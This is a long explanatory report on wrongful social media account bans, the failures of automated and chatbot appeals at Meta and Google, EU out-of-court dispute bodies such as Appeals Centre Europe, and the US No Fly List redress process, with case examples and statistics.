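Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied any wider problem. However, a member of South Korea's parliament wrote that Meta's office there had acknowledged "excessively" blocking some accounts during a global crackdown on child abuse material, according to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*. If that is accurate, at least some of the bans came from a deliberate decision to enforce more aggressively. Because the offense is so rare, acting on weaker evidence can easily lead a platform to ban more innocent people than offenders.

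### Hacked accounts and false alarms about hacking

Sometimes the software judges a post correctly, but the account's owner didn't write it. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them (The Next Web, *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*, 2026, citing The New York Times). A reviewer who only rechecks the post will confirm the ban. The evidence that clears the owner is in the login records, which might show that someone logged in from a new device in another country and changed the password an hour before the post.

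Hijacking is common enough to be a plausible cause of some wrongful bans. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. Several people who wrote to the Oversight Board said strangers had taken over their accounts before Meta disabled them.

To stop hijackers, platforms lock accounts that behave oddly, and some of these locks are mistakes. In November 2026, Google locked out Noah Dunnagan, the developer whose case opened the discussion of false positives above. In its notice, Google alleged that a bot had created his account or used it alongside several others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan had created the account a few years earlier. Many developers assumed that Google was punishing him for how he used Antigravity, so its chief executive,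 Sundar Pichai, replied publicly. He blamed "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage" and said Google was looking at how to handle such cases better, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

Google added that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally lose only that service, and only after a warning. But a false security alarm can still lock a user out of everything, as Sharma points out. Suspected hacking victims are therefore treated more harshly than rule-breakers. There is a decent reason for this, since a thief with the password can read the owner's mail and reset other passwords, and blocking one service would leave the thief inside the rest. But an owner whose account is wrongly flagged then needs a fast way back in. Google may delete an account after it has been disabled for a year. It says it deletes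 nothing straight away, but some users wrote on X that files and emails were missing when they got back in, according to TechSpot.

### Bans that spread to linked accounts

When a platform bans an account, it often closes connected accounts too, so that the user cannot carry on from one of them. In the case before the Oversight Board, Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same man, two of which he had used to target the same journalist.

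Banning linked accounts is risky when the first ban is wrong, or when the link is a phone or address that a whole family shares. In Atlanta, Meta disabled Tara Hanover's accounts, citing child sexual exploitation, and also disabled her teenage daughter's accounts, according to WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram*. One ban may have led to the other, though that isn't established.

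Linking also gets some people banned again when they seek help. Some users told the Oversight Board that they had opened new accounts after a ban to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription advertised as including access to support staff. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts because its rules forbid banned users from returning.

### How common wrongful bans are

Nobody outside the companies can say how common wrongful bans are. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Oversight Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Most are probably fake accounts that no real person misses. A petition demanding explanations and human review had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but a signature doesn't prove that a ban was wrong. The group behind the petition also offers account recovery services, according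 to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report.

Meta publishes error figures, but they cover posts and other content, and they look low because they measure wrongful removals as a share of all content rather than of removed content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That total runs to hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of them ordinary content, such as holiday photos, that no filter would remove. A platform that removed two posts in every thousand and got four in ten of those removals wrong would still report an error rate of 0.08%.

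In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistaken, as SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts. Meta later said it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by early 2025. But a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in the last quarter of that year, according to Meta.

### How the appeals fail

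Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. She told The Canadian Press that she could reach only chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). Meta said her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She appealed, and within minutes learned that Meta had closed her case and would not accept another appeal, according to a CBC report relayed by SmarterArticles. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, but its "enhanced support" was another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her limit of support interactions.

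Ault suspects that somebody tried to hack her. She found a record of suspicious login attempts, and Meta's records linked her phone number to a person in India. Nobody has established whether she is right. A reviewer with access to the logs could have checked, but the appeal gave her no usable way to raise her suspicion.

Other users wait longer for an equally final answer. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers from Portugal until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing fraud and deception. Meta took a week to reject the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision," according to The Next Web. That month Meta had announced that it would use AI more for both bans and appeals. It says its new tools make fewer mistakes than its staff.

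Software can examine a post in seconds, so a quick refusal doesn't prove that the review was careless. But the Oversight Board said appeals are ineffective if they put the same decision through the same automated process. A program that mistook a bikini photo for child abuse will usually repeat the mistake unless it gets new information. The obvious ways to get that information are to ask the user for an explanation and to check the login history.

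A human reviewer doesn't always help either. "Ryan", a former teacher in London, spent a month appealing against a ban for child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account and apologized at the end of July 2025, but within hours of a BBC inquiry it banned him again, and he was banned from Facebook too. John Kosich, a television reporter in Cleveland, got his account back by paying for Meta Verified, but lost it again a few days later. CTV News reported that after two weeks of this, Meta told him it could do nothing more to stop it. In both cases Meta seems to have restored the account without removing whatever had triggered the ban.

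A banned user who can't sign in may be unable to see the reasons for the ban or open the form for contesting it. Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they could not appeal at all or download their own photos and messages.

### Rescue by a reporter or an employee

Many of the users known to have got their accounts back had help that an ordinary user lacks.

| User | Accusation | What preceded the account's return |
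|---|---|---|
| Yassmine Boussihmed, dress shop owner, Netherlands | Breach of account integrity rules | Questions from the BBC, months after the ban |
| "Lucia", Texas | Child sexual exploitation | An appeal, then a BBC inquiry about seven hours before |
| Madison Archer, beautician, Australia | Child sexual exploitation | A refused appeal, then an inquiry from ABC News |
| Athenia Rodney, New York | Child exploitation material | Identity documents, a complaint to a federal agency and messages to Meta staff, all without result, then The New York Times |
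| Noah Dunnagan, developer | Use by a bot | A viral post and a promise from a Google DeepMind employee |

These cases are not a fair sample, because reporters choose people whose innocence looks convincing, and users who win an ordinary appeal have no reason to call a newspaper. Duncan Edmonstone, a cancer patient in England who relies on support groups on Facebook, got back in after 12 days, and the BBC does not attribute this to its own intervention. But a press inquiry adds little evidence about the user, so if Meta could see its mistake within hours of one, it probably already had the necessary information and had failed to use it during the appeal.

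Contacts inside a platform also matter for people who report abuse. In the Oversight Board's case, two posts threatened the journalist by showing a bullseye over her face. Meta, which has also closed the accounts of people who threatened nobody, acted on the posts only after she complained to employees she knew.

That is also the best argument for tough enforcement. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and images involving children, and some of their owners presumably appealed. Leaving all of those owners' accounts open during long appeals would put children at risk. But only the suspension needs to be fast, so a platform can suspend an account immediately and still examine the appeal properly before making the ban permanent.

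### What the Oversight Board asked for

In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban on a man who had threatened a journalist. His Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and was close to the strike threshold, and Meta had already restricted it ten times. The ban was uncontroversial, and the decision matters more for the public comments the Board received. More than 750 met its terms, largely from users who didn't understand their own bans or thought the stated reason was wrong.

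The Board responded with five principles for all social media companies:

1. Publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban.
2. Give banned users detailed reasons, including whether automation or a government request played a part, and keep those reasons available after the login stops working.
3. Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
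4. Let users explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
5. Report how many accounts the company disables and under which rules.

The Board also wanted a penalty between losing livestreaming and losing the account, such as a fixed period in which the user can read but not post. For egregious violations with mitigating circumstances, it suggested a long suspension with an end date. Either would limit the damage from a mistake, much as automatic expiry does for blocklists.

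The principles don't bind Meta. The case was a pilot, so the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations, and it still can't hear appeals from banned users. McConnell credits Meta with starting to address some of the problems, because its AI support assistant, launched earlier in 2026, is meant to show users why a post was removed and how to appeal. When The Canadian Press asked that September about the case of Ault, who had spent days talking to chatbots, Meta pointed to a blog post about its support tools, including the assistant.

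### The European Commission's findings and the 30% figure

In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals breach the Digital Services Act, because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence when they contested a decision. Meta denied breaking the law. The company can respond and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. If that decision goes against Meta, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

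Other Commission figures are more favorable to internal appeals. Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or roughly 50 million. That is far more than journalists could obtain by calling press offices. For someone who has lost a post, filing a complaint is worth the few minutes it takes.

The 30% reversal rate is weak evidence about account bans because it combines them with decisions about individual posts and other content. If bans were 1% of the contested decisions and platforms reversed none of them, the overall rate would still be 30% if platforms reversed 30.3% of the rest. The rate also doesn't show that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, since users choose which ones to contest. The other 70% of contested decisions may include many against users like Hanson, whose appeals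 failed. In the EU, such users can still take their cases to an independent dispute body.

Separate figures for bans would answer part of this question. The Oversight Board's list of what platforms should report includes the number of accounts disabled, the rule applied, government requests and referrals to the police, but not how many bans users appealed or how many the platform reversed.

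## Do independent appeal bodies get banned users their accounts back?

When a platform rejects an appeal, users in the European Union can take the dispute to an independent body for free. These bodies have got some posts restored but very few accounts, mainly because platforms rarely give them the evidence behind a ban. By March 2026, one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions and had been able to examine the evidence in fewer than 150 of those cases.

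### The four steps of an appeal

The Digital Services Act gives a banned user four steps.

1. Reasons. Article 17 requires the platform to give a "clear and specific" explanation of the ban and to tell the user where to challenge it.
2. Internal complaint. Article 20 lets the user ask the platform itself to reconsider.
3. Outside review. Article 21 lets the user choose a certified dispute settlement body, which must decide within 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 8 out of court dispute resolution settlement a new regime*.
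4. Court. A judge can order the platform to restore the account. Users can sue at any stage, but few would pay a lawyer to recover an Instagram page.

The process often goes wrong at the first step. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the case of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. Meta disabled his Facebook account and then the linked Instagram accounts of his podcast and an equipment rental project. He said that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. Meta says it gives reasons as the Act requires.

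### Who pays, and why rulings don't bind

National regulators certify the outside bodies, and by September 2026 there were eleven. The platform pays the body's fees. The body may charge the user only a nominal amount, which the platform refunds if the user wins, according to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024). All eleven are now free for users. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

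In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue that this encourages quantity over quality. Users choose the body, so any body that charges them loses cases to those that don't. The three write from the position of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject, and platforms pay for every extra case. But they raise a fair point about the evidence behind the system. In a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that platforms made more accurate decisions when users could turn to an outside body. Complainants in the game paid a substantial fee, refunded if they won, and the rulings bound the platform. The EU's system has neither feature, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether it will improve moderation.

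A refundable fee might discourage weak complaints. It wouldn't make platforms hand over evidence, though, which is the bigger problem for banned users.

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because experts and policymakers feared that private bodies would otherwise take over the work of the courts. Platforms must still engage with the bodies "in good faith", which the Act doesn't define in detail. Appeals Centre Europe argues that good faith includes supplying the disputed content in every eligible case. A platform that supplies the content, considers the ruling and rejects it has not necessarily broken the law.

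### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, and now gets its funding from the fees platforms pay for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. It insists it is independent of Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* for that year. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default, without seeing the content, because the platform had not supplied the material needed for a review. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases it could review.

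Users won 88% of all cases if default decisions count as wins, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the material. Results also differ greatly by type of dispute.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after a review | Overturned after a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left harmful content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
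| Platform suspended the account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre can often review a post that is still online by following the user's link, even if the platform sends nothing. A suspended account has usually disappeared from public view, so the centre depends on the platform.

The appeal body overturned 25 of 56 reviewed suspensions on Facebook, 6 of 20 on Instagram and 14 of 56 on TikTok. Across these three platforms, 45 people won based on the evidence, fewer than 1% of those with an eligible suspension dispute.

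The 35% is a poor estimate of how many bans are wrong, because the platforms decided which cases the centre could review. They may have found the material more easily for clear violations, or been more willing to send it when they expected to win. TikTok is also overrepresented, with about four in ten of the reviewed cases, although most suspension disputes concerned Meta. Still, the centre upheld most of the bans it examined, so it doesn't seem to side with users automatically.

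In the year to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). These figures look better for users than earlier ones, but part of the increase probably comes from disputes about scams that platforms had left online. The centre found that the content broke the rules in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. On suspensions, the centre noted "some improvement" in what Meta supplied but said users of all platforms still often failed to get a meaningful outcome.

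### Bans that the centre would not hear

Many of the people with the most distressing bans could not use the centre, because in the year to March 2026 its scope excluded hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Both come up often in complaints about wrongful bans. These exclusions probably explain some of the roughly 9,000 suspension requests that the centre could not take, though it also turned away users who gave too little information or had lost their accounts more than six months earlier.

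Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that Hungary's body has rejected hacking cases too, because it found no distinct decision in them that a user could challenge under Article 21. This is hard on the owner of a hacked account, because only the platform can lift a ban that the hacker may have caused.

Child abuse cases need care, since a platform can't simply email suspected abuse images to an outside reviewer. But a user banned over an innocent family photo especially needs someone to look at it. The centre seems to have since begun accepting some disputes in this area. Irish Legal News reported in November 2026 that 29% of the centre's eligible Irish disputes concerned child exploitation and abuse, though those may include complaints about posts that platforms left online.

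A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), may help some of the others. It opened that September and accepts disputes over suspensions if the platform acted because of illegal content. Someone Meta bans under its own rules, without calling the content illegal, may not qualify.

### Why platforms don't send the evidence

When the centre receives an eligible suspension dispute, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

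Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the disputed post or account. TikTok often said this about posts in 2025, according to Courthouse News. Appeals Centre Europe says users have already provided all the details that the platforms agreed were necessary. The platforms' explanation may still be true in some cases. Eder and colleagues note that some companies struggle to trace a moderation decision through their internal systems, which makes it hard to assemble an account's history. But a company will have difficulty defending a ban if it can't find the reason for it.

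In 2025 YouTube objected on privacy grounds, telling Courthouse News that the centre lacked the safeguards to receive user data and that YouTube would share nothing without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The two sides later signed one, and YouTube sent its first material. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, YouTube's owner, and received two. The agreement was in place for about half of that year, so the lack of one can't explain why Google sent so little during that time.

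Some platforms have also claimed that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The centre says they are wrong. Platforms ban many people only after several violations, so if the claim were correct, these users could challenge the removal of each post but not the loss of their account.

The industry has also complained about procedure. In its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the technology trade association CCIA asks the bodies to check whether a case is admissible before forwarding it, identify the content precisely and protect confidential data. These requests are reasonable, and the centre now does at least the first. TikTok responded to the criticism by saying it had engaged with the centre through meetings and emails, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

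Part of the problem may be that the centre mainly asks platforms for a post. Most of the eligible suspensions were for supposed breaches of the platforms' "account policies". If a platform thinks an account is fake, or closes it because of a link to another banned account, there may be no offending post. Soza Martínez's Instagram accounts are an example. The centre complains that platforms sometimes send only the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use. Login records or the reason for linking two accounts would be much more useful.

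Platforms also lose little by sending nothing, because they pay the fee either way and the default decision that follows doesn't oblige them to do anything.

### Why a default win may restore nothing

Suppose Facebook bans a baker for fraud, and she appeals to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre asks Meta for the post behind the ban. If Meta doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may rule in her favor. But her bakery's page stays offline unless Meta chooses to restore it.

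The default decision also gives Meta no information that might change its mind, because the centre has found only that Meta failed to send the baker's posts, not that they were honest. It gives her little help if she decides to sue. Eder and colleagues point out that a well-argued ruling can encourage a user to go to court, but a default decision contains no assessment of the ban. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from frustrated users who expected more.

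Making default decisions binding would help wrongly banned users, but it would also give some scammers and abusers their accounts back just because a file was missing. The centre upheld about two-thirds of the suspensions it could review, including that of a Dutch TikTok user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. Fining platforms that persistently withhold evidence would put pressure on them without automatically restoring accounts.

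### Talks instead of penalties

So far the European Commission has mostly relied on talks. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission have been discussing best-practice recommendations throughout 2026 and had not finished by mid-November. The Commission also held a workshop with the largest platforms and national regulators on October 20.

In November the European Commission published an outside study of the system, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. The researchers identified five problem areas: which decisions the bodies may review, how the two sides exchange information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, the fees, and whether platforms carry out the rulings. They recommended clearer law and closer cooperation. They deliberately did not judge whether any platform had broken the rules.

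The Commission has secured firmer commitments from Meta on internal complaints. On November 30, 2026, it closed the part of its case about Meta's appeals by making these commitments legally binding. People who contest a decision will be able to write an explanation and add up to three documents as evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to introduce the changes.

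This could help someone whose account a hacker has misused, because a reviewer could now see the owner's explanation and evidence, provided someone reads them. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026. She told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that Meta should explain who will examine the files and how automation will be used. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission said that closing the case did not mean Meta met all the rules, but it had no open proceedings on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes in early December.

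### What users have got back

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. That figure is high partly because of missing evidence. Where User Rights expected the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information, almost always for the user. In cases with a full legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time.

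User Rights measures implementation in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the platform's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation, which was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. This share includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and no change was needed. The second is the share of complainants who got what they wanted, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

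These numbers need some caution because all five people who wrote the analysis by Eder and colleagues work for organizations that benefit if platforms take the system seriously. Two work for User Rights and three for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. The figures also combine posts with accounts, so they don't show how many banned users returned. But TikTok and Meta work under the same law, so the system's design alone can't explain such a large contrast between them.

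Appeals Centre Europe can't provide comparable rates because platforms don't consistently tell it what they do with its decisions. It does know of some decisions about content that platforms carried out. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with blurred nipples, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. Platforms have a much worse record on harmful posts they left online. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

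The system has also worked as intended for some accounts. In 2025 TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the centre the post. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok replied that it had done so. In content disputes, platforms have supplied evidence and accepted the result of an outside review often enough to make the bodies a useful check on at least some platforms, but this remains rare for accounts. Most banned users with an eligible dispute have received a ruling in their favor without anyone outside the company examining the ban.

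A complaint is still worth filing, since it is free and the platform may reverse its decision before a ruling. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was above half for one platform and around 2% for another. Appeals Centre Europe now also lets users give the platform a chance to reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it. This may suit banned users better than waiting for a default decision, because the platform can check its own records and restore the account without sending the evidence to anyone.

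## Can a person wrongly placed on a no-fly list get off it?

Some people get off the American No Fly List, but it can take years, and they may never learn why they were on it. Judges can read the government's secret evidence, but the person who needs to answer it usually can't. In appeals against account bans, by contrast, the outside reviewers themselves often lack the evidence because platforms don't send it.

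### How a name gets onto the list

The No Fly List is part of the terrorist watchlist, a database of known and suspected terrorists that the US government set up after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The watchlist held more than a million names in 2024, according to appeals court judge Henderson in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026). Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) cites a CBS report from a year earlier that put the number at about two million, up from 120,000 when the government first combined its lists. The FBI told CBS that it would remove older entries with too little identifying information, which may explain part of the difference. Most people on the watchlist are foreigners with no known connection to the United States.

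A name goes through four steps before it stops anyone at an airport.

1. Nomination. An intelligence agency, a law enforcement agency or a foreign ally proposes the name. The FBI handles purely domestic cases, and the National Counterterrorism Center screens the international ones.
2. Acceptance. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs together with other agencies, decides whether there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is a known or suspected terrorist.
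3. Sub-list. The Center decides whether the person also belongs on a stricter list, such as the No Fly List.
4. Match. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares passengers with the list before they fly.

For the No Fly List, the Center must also find that the person poses a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, domestic terrorism against the homeland, international terrorism against US government facilities abroad, or any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the other categories.

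| Category | What it takes | Typical effect | Can an American find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion and one of four threats | No flights to, from or over the US | Yes, by applying after an airline refuses boarding |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion and secret criteria | Extra screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight | No |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same as for the Selectee List | No |
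| Others on the watchlist | Reasonable suspicion | Immigration problems for permanent residents | No |
| Exceptions | A connection to a suspect | Loss of benefits such as faster airport screening | No |

Agencies also consult the watchlist when they issue passports, visas and security clearances. Police officers who stop a listed driver see a warning to approach with caution, and the FBI instructs them not to tell the driver about it.

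### Mistaken identity and mistaken listing

Screeners may stop an innocent traveler because she shares a name or a date of birth with somebody on the list. This kind of mistaken match is fairly easy to fix. Once she has shown who she is, the TSA can put her on a "Cleared List" and give her a seven-digit number to enter when she books a flight. Border officers can add a note to their own system not to pull her aside again. The government can do this without revealing anything about the person it was really looking for.

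Proving your identity doesn't help if you are the person listed. In January 2005, police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her there by accident. The nomination form asked him to check the lists she should not be on, and he checked the ones she should be on instead. He discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. The government conceded that she was not a threat, and in 2014 a federal judge ordered it, in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, to correct all the records the error had reached and to tell her that she was no longer on the No Fly List.

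Few mistaken listings are as clear-cut as hers. GAO explains that an agency may later find that its information about a person was false, or that somebody added an innocent traveler's details to a suspect's record. An entry can also be reasonable at first but go out of date, for instance because the person has broken off contact with a suspect. Email blocklists let old entries expire, but the Center relies on periodic reviews, and national security officials told CBS that it lacked the staff to regularly audit every file. They admitted that some people on the list should probably come off.

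### The redress program before and after 2015

Travelers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Before 2015, the program forwarded the complaint to the Center, which checked whether the traveler was on the No Fly List and, if so, whether he still belonged there. The traveler then received a letter saying the review was complete. The letter neither confirmed nor denied that he had been on the list, so he could learn whether the complaint had worked only by buying another ticket and going to the airport.

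Thirteen Americans who could not board flights challenged this system in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that it violated due process because it did not tell people that they were on the list or why, which left them no real chance to respond. The government revised the program in 2015. An American on the No Fly List can now challenge the listing in five stages.

1. The TSA, which runs the program, asks the Center whether the traveler is on the list. About 98% of all inquiries turn out to have no connection with anyone on the watchlist.
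2. If the traveler is on the No Fly List, a letter tells him so and offers more information.
3. If he asks for it, he receives an unclassified summary of the reasons, where the government considers one possible. He can answer in writing and send evidence.
4. The Center considers his answer, and either removes him or recommends that the TSA keep him on the list.
5. The head of the TSA makes the final decision, which he can challenge in court.

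The new stages are open only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, which excludes most people on the watchlist and would have excluded Ibrahim.

In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court in California considered the claims of four *Latif* plaintiffs who were still on the list. It held that the revised procedure had given them due process, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and offered no live hearing.

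### How many people get off

Between December 2021 and September 2023, Americans sent the program roughly 20,000 inquiries. GAO found that only 289 of them, about 1.5%, involved the watchlist. Most of the others came from people with a different problem, such as being randomly selected for a search.

Of the 289 complaints, 21 came from people whom screeners had confused with someone on the list. The other 268 came from people who were on it. The government removed 88 of them, moved 9 to a less restrictive category and left 171 where they were. So about a third of the listed Americans who complained got off the watchlist altogether.

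Like other overturn rates, this one doesn't measure the share of all entries that are wrong. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that removals may reflect new information but may also show that errors are widespread. The Center is supposed to review every listed American twice a year, and those reviews had left the 88 on the list until they complained. Some may have supplied facts the Center could not have known. In other cases, the complaint probably just made somebody look at the file more carefully.

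There is much less data on the newer stages. Over the same 22 months, nine Americans on the No Fly List asked why they were on it. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive category, and the other eight were still waiting at the end of the period. Only one person appealed to the head of the TSA, and that person stayed on the list. The agencies would not let GAO publish the number of Americans on the watchlist, so there is no way to tell what share of listed Americans these nine represent.

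The program also had no overall time limits. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the agencies set such limits. The agencies that responded agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, but by August they had carried out only one, and the recommendation on time limits was still open.

### When reasons are specific enough to answer

Being told the reason for a listing helps only if the reason contains something the person can dispute. The government told one American, Tarhuni, that it was concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He sent a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government removed him from the list partly because of it.

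Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, was given much less detail to respond to. Emirates refused to let him board a flight from Pakistan to the United States in 2019. In January 2022 the government told him that it was concerned about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and his "candor" in an FBI interview in 2012. He was 16 or 17 when the FBI interviewed him, and the questions covered his contacts and activities in Pakistan since 2008, when he was 12 or 13. The summary quoted in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* does not name the organization or identify a false answer.

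Khalid replied that he had told the truth as he remembered it, had no links with foreign terrorists and was unable to carry out an attack. He probably couldn't have said much more, because unlike Tarhuni, who could account for particular journeys, he had to prove that he did not have an unspecified association. In June 2022 the head of the TSA decided to keep him on the list, adding that further reasons had to stay secret.

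### The case for secrecy

The government argues that suspects who learn they are on the watchlist could change their behavior, avoid detection, warn their associates or destroy evidence. A detailed explanation could also expose an informant or show which phone the authorities were tapping. If a terrorist group could check its members one by one, it would soon know which of them it could safely send on a plane.

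This is a strong argument for keeping the wider watchlist secret, because a suspect can't infer much from an extra search at the airport, which may be random. The argument is weaker for someone an airline has already refused to carry. He can usually guess that he is on the no-fly list, so a letter confirming it reveals little.

The judge in *Latif* agreed that some information had to stay secret, but did not accept that this justified telling people nothing. She suggested that the government could write unclassified summaries, which the revised program uses, or show its reasons to lawyers with security clearances. A cleared lawyer could help someone like Khalid more than a summary could, by pointing out that a witness had a grudge or that a date was impossible, without showing him the evidence.

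According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege in a lawsuit, which can keep information from the people suing. The federal appeals court in Washington says it relies on evidence that one side has not seen "only in the most extraordinary circumstances", but it did so in Khalid's case. The judges read the sealed file, ruled in April 2026 that the government could keep it from Khalid and his lawyers, and found that it justified the TSA's decision.

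Having judges read the evidence privately offers some protection, since they could reject an unsupported listing. But they judge the evidence without hearing from the person best placed to spot mistakes in it. Khalid suspected that the case against him relied on statements by his estranged mother, whom he considered unreliable. He could only guess at this, and the public part of the ruling does not settle whether he was right.

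The judges also asked only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as sufficient, not whether they themselves thought Khalid was dangerous. They described their role in such cases as "highly deferential". The TSA's analysis had closely followed the Center's recommendation, and the court considered this reasonable because the Center knows more about terrorism. So if the Center has made a mistake that isn't obvious from its own file, neither the TSA nor the court is likely to catch it.

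Khalid argued that the ban violated his right to move freely. The court replied that Americans have a right to travel but no fundamental right to do so by plane, and that he could use other means. It also weighed his interests against national security and held that the redress program gave him enough of a hearing. But Khalid now lives in Pakistan, and to visit the United States, where he is a citizen, he would have to fly to Mexico or Canada and cross the border by land, according to Papers, Please!'s *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026).

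### Two courts with half the case each

Khalid wanted to challenge both his place on the No Fly List and the underlying watchlist entry, but these challenges go to different courts. An appeals court hears challenges to a TSA order directly and reviews only the file the TSA had. A district court hears challenges to the Center's decisions, and the person suing may be able to demand documents and question officials there.

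The appeals court said that it could review the TSA's order but not the watchlist entry, because it had no power over the Center. In a second ruling on the same day, it held by two votes to one that the district court couldn't help Khalid with the entry either. Everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so if the district court took him off the watchlist, he would come off the No Fly List too. That would undo the TSA's order, which only the appeals court may set aside.

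So Khalid has to get off the No Fly List before he can challenge the entry that put him there. Henderson, who wrote for the majority, called this an "ordering problem" and said review was only temporarily unavailable. Khalid could apply to the redress program again after his next travel problem, and the Center might decide differently on newer evidence.

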